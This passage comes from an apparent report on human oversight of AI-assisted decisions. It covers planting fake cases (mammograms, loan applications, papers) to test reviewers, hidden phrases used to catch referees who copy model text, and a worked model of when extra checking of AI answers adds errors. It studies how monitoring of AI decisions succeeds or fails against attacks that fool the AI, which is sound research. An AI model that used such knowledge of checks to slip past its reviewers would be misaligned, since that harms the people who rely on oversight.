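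Evans and colleagues showed that seeding is possible in medicine. They invented names and records for the planted patients and kept the results out of official files. They told a radiologist about a planted case only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The cases tested only whether radiologists found cancer. To test whether radiologists resist an AI's wrong answer, a hospital would also have to plant the wrong answer, and correct it before anyone acted on it.

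A radiologist who read 50 cases a day, 2.9 per cent of them planted, would take about 14 weeks to see 100 planted cases. That is feasible, though each planted mammogram takes far longer to read than a bag in security screening. The planted cases would also have to look real to radiologists. Early forged mammograms had visible grid patterns, which a reader could learn to look for instead of the disease.

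A bank could submit invented loan applications at the start of its process. This would test the screening model as well as the staff, including on applications that score too low for review. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10 per cent of its threat images each year, but a bank would probably need to replace its examples much faster because fraudsters can change their methods quickly.

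Seeding fake papers among submissions suits peer review poorly. If 2.9 per cent of papers were fake and each referee received four, fewer than one referee in eight would see a fake, and those who did could spend hours on it. A conference might learn how referees perform as a group, but not which of them fail to check. The hidden phrases used by ICML take less of referees' time, but they show only whether a referee copied a model's text, not whether the referee can find a flaw.

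### When more checking makes decisions worse

Stronger review takes more time. Chen and Howe compared two ways of screening simulated mammograms, using students or other lay participants instead of radiologists. In the first, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person examined each image, and the researchers added about 71 images with artificial targets for every 100 original ones, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44 per cent.

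With the artificial targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. In the first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe do not recommend a clinical trial. Airports use far fewer artificial threats, so the drawbacks are smaller there.

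More suspicious reviewers also overrule more good advice. When the doctors in the study by Srinivasan and Thomason disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they kept their own wrong answer 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Working alone, they were wrong on about 26 per cent of cases, and the AI's errors were random, so even at the 40 per cent rate they would reject about 10 per cent of all correct AI diagnoses.

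Suppose the task is easier and reviewers wrongly overrule only 2 per cent of the correct AI answers they check. The AI makes 1,000 natural errors in 100,000 cases, and attacks fool it nine times out of ten. A check corrects an AI error 80 per cent of the time, whatever its cause. A new rule raises the check rate from 20 to 60 per cent.

| Attacked cases | Check rate | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Final errors | Attacks that get through |
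|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1,009 | 161 | 396 | 1,244 | 8 |
| 10 | 60% | 1,009 | 484 | 1,188 | 1,713 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 2,800 | 448 | 389 | 2,741 | 1,512 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 2,800 | 1,344 | 1,166 | 2,622 | 936 |

With ten attacks, the rule stops about three more of them but adds about 470 errors overall. It also requires 40,000 more checks, which would take over 3,300 hours at five minutes each. With 2,000 attacks, the same rule reduces total errors. The rule starts to reduce errors when the AI is wrong in about 2.4 per cent of cases, because below that level each extra check causes more errors than it prevents on average.

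Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. With ten attacks, the rule would still be worthwhile if an engineered error did more than about 160 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is possible if the ordinary error leads to a repeated scan and the engineered one leaves a cancer untreated.

The organisation can also reduce how often reviewers wrongly overrule the AI. If reviewers had to use a second source to confirm a disagreement before overruling the AI, and this cut wrongful overrules from 2 to 0.5 per cent of checks, extra checks would reduce errors whenever the AI was wrong in more than about 0.6 per cent of cases. Reviewers would need the second source for only a small share of cases, because even at the higher check rate in this example they overrule the AI in at most about 2,500 of 100,000.
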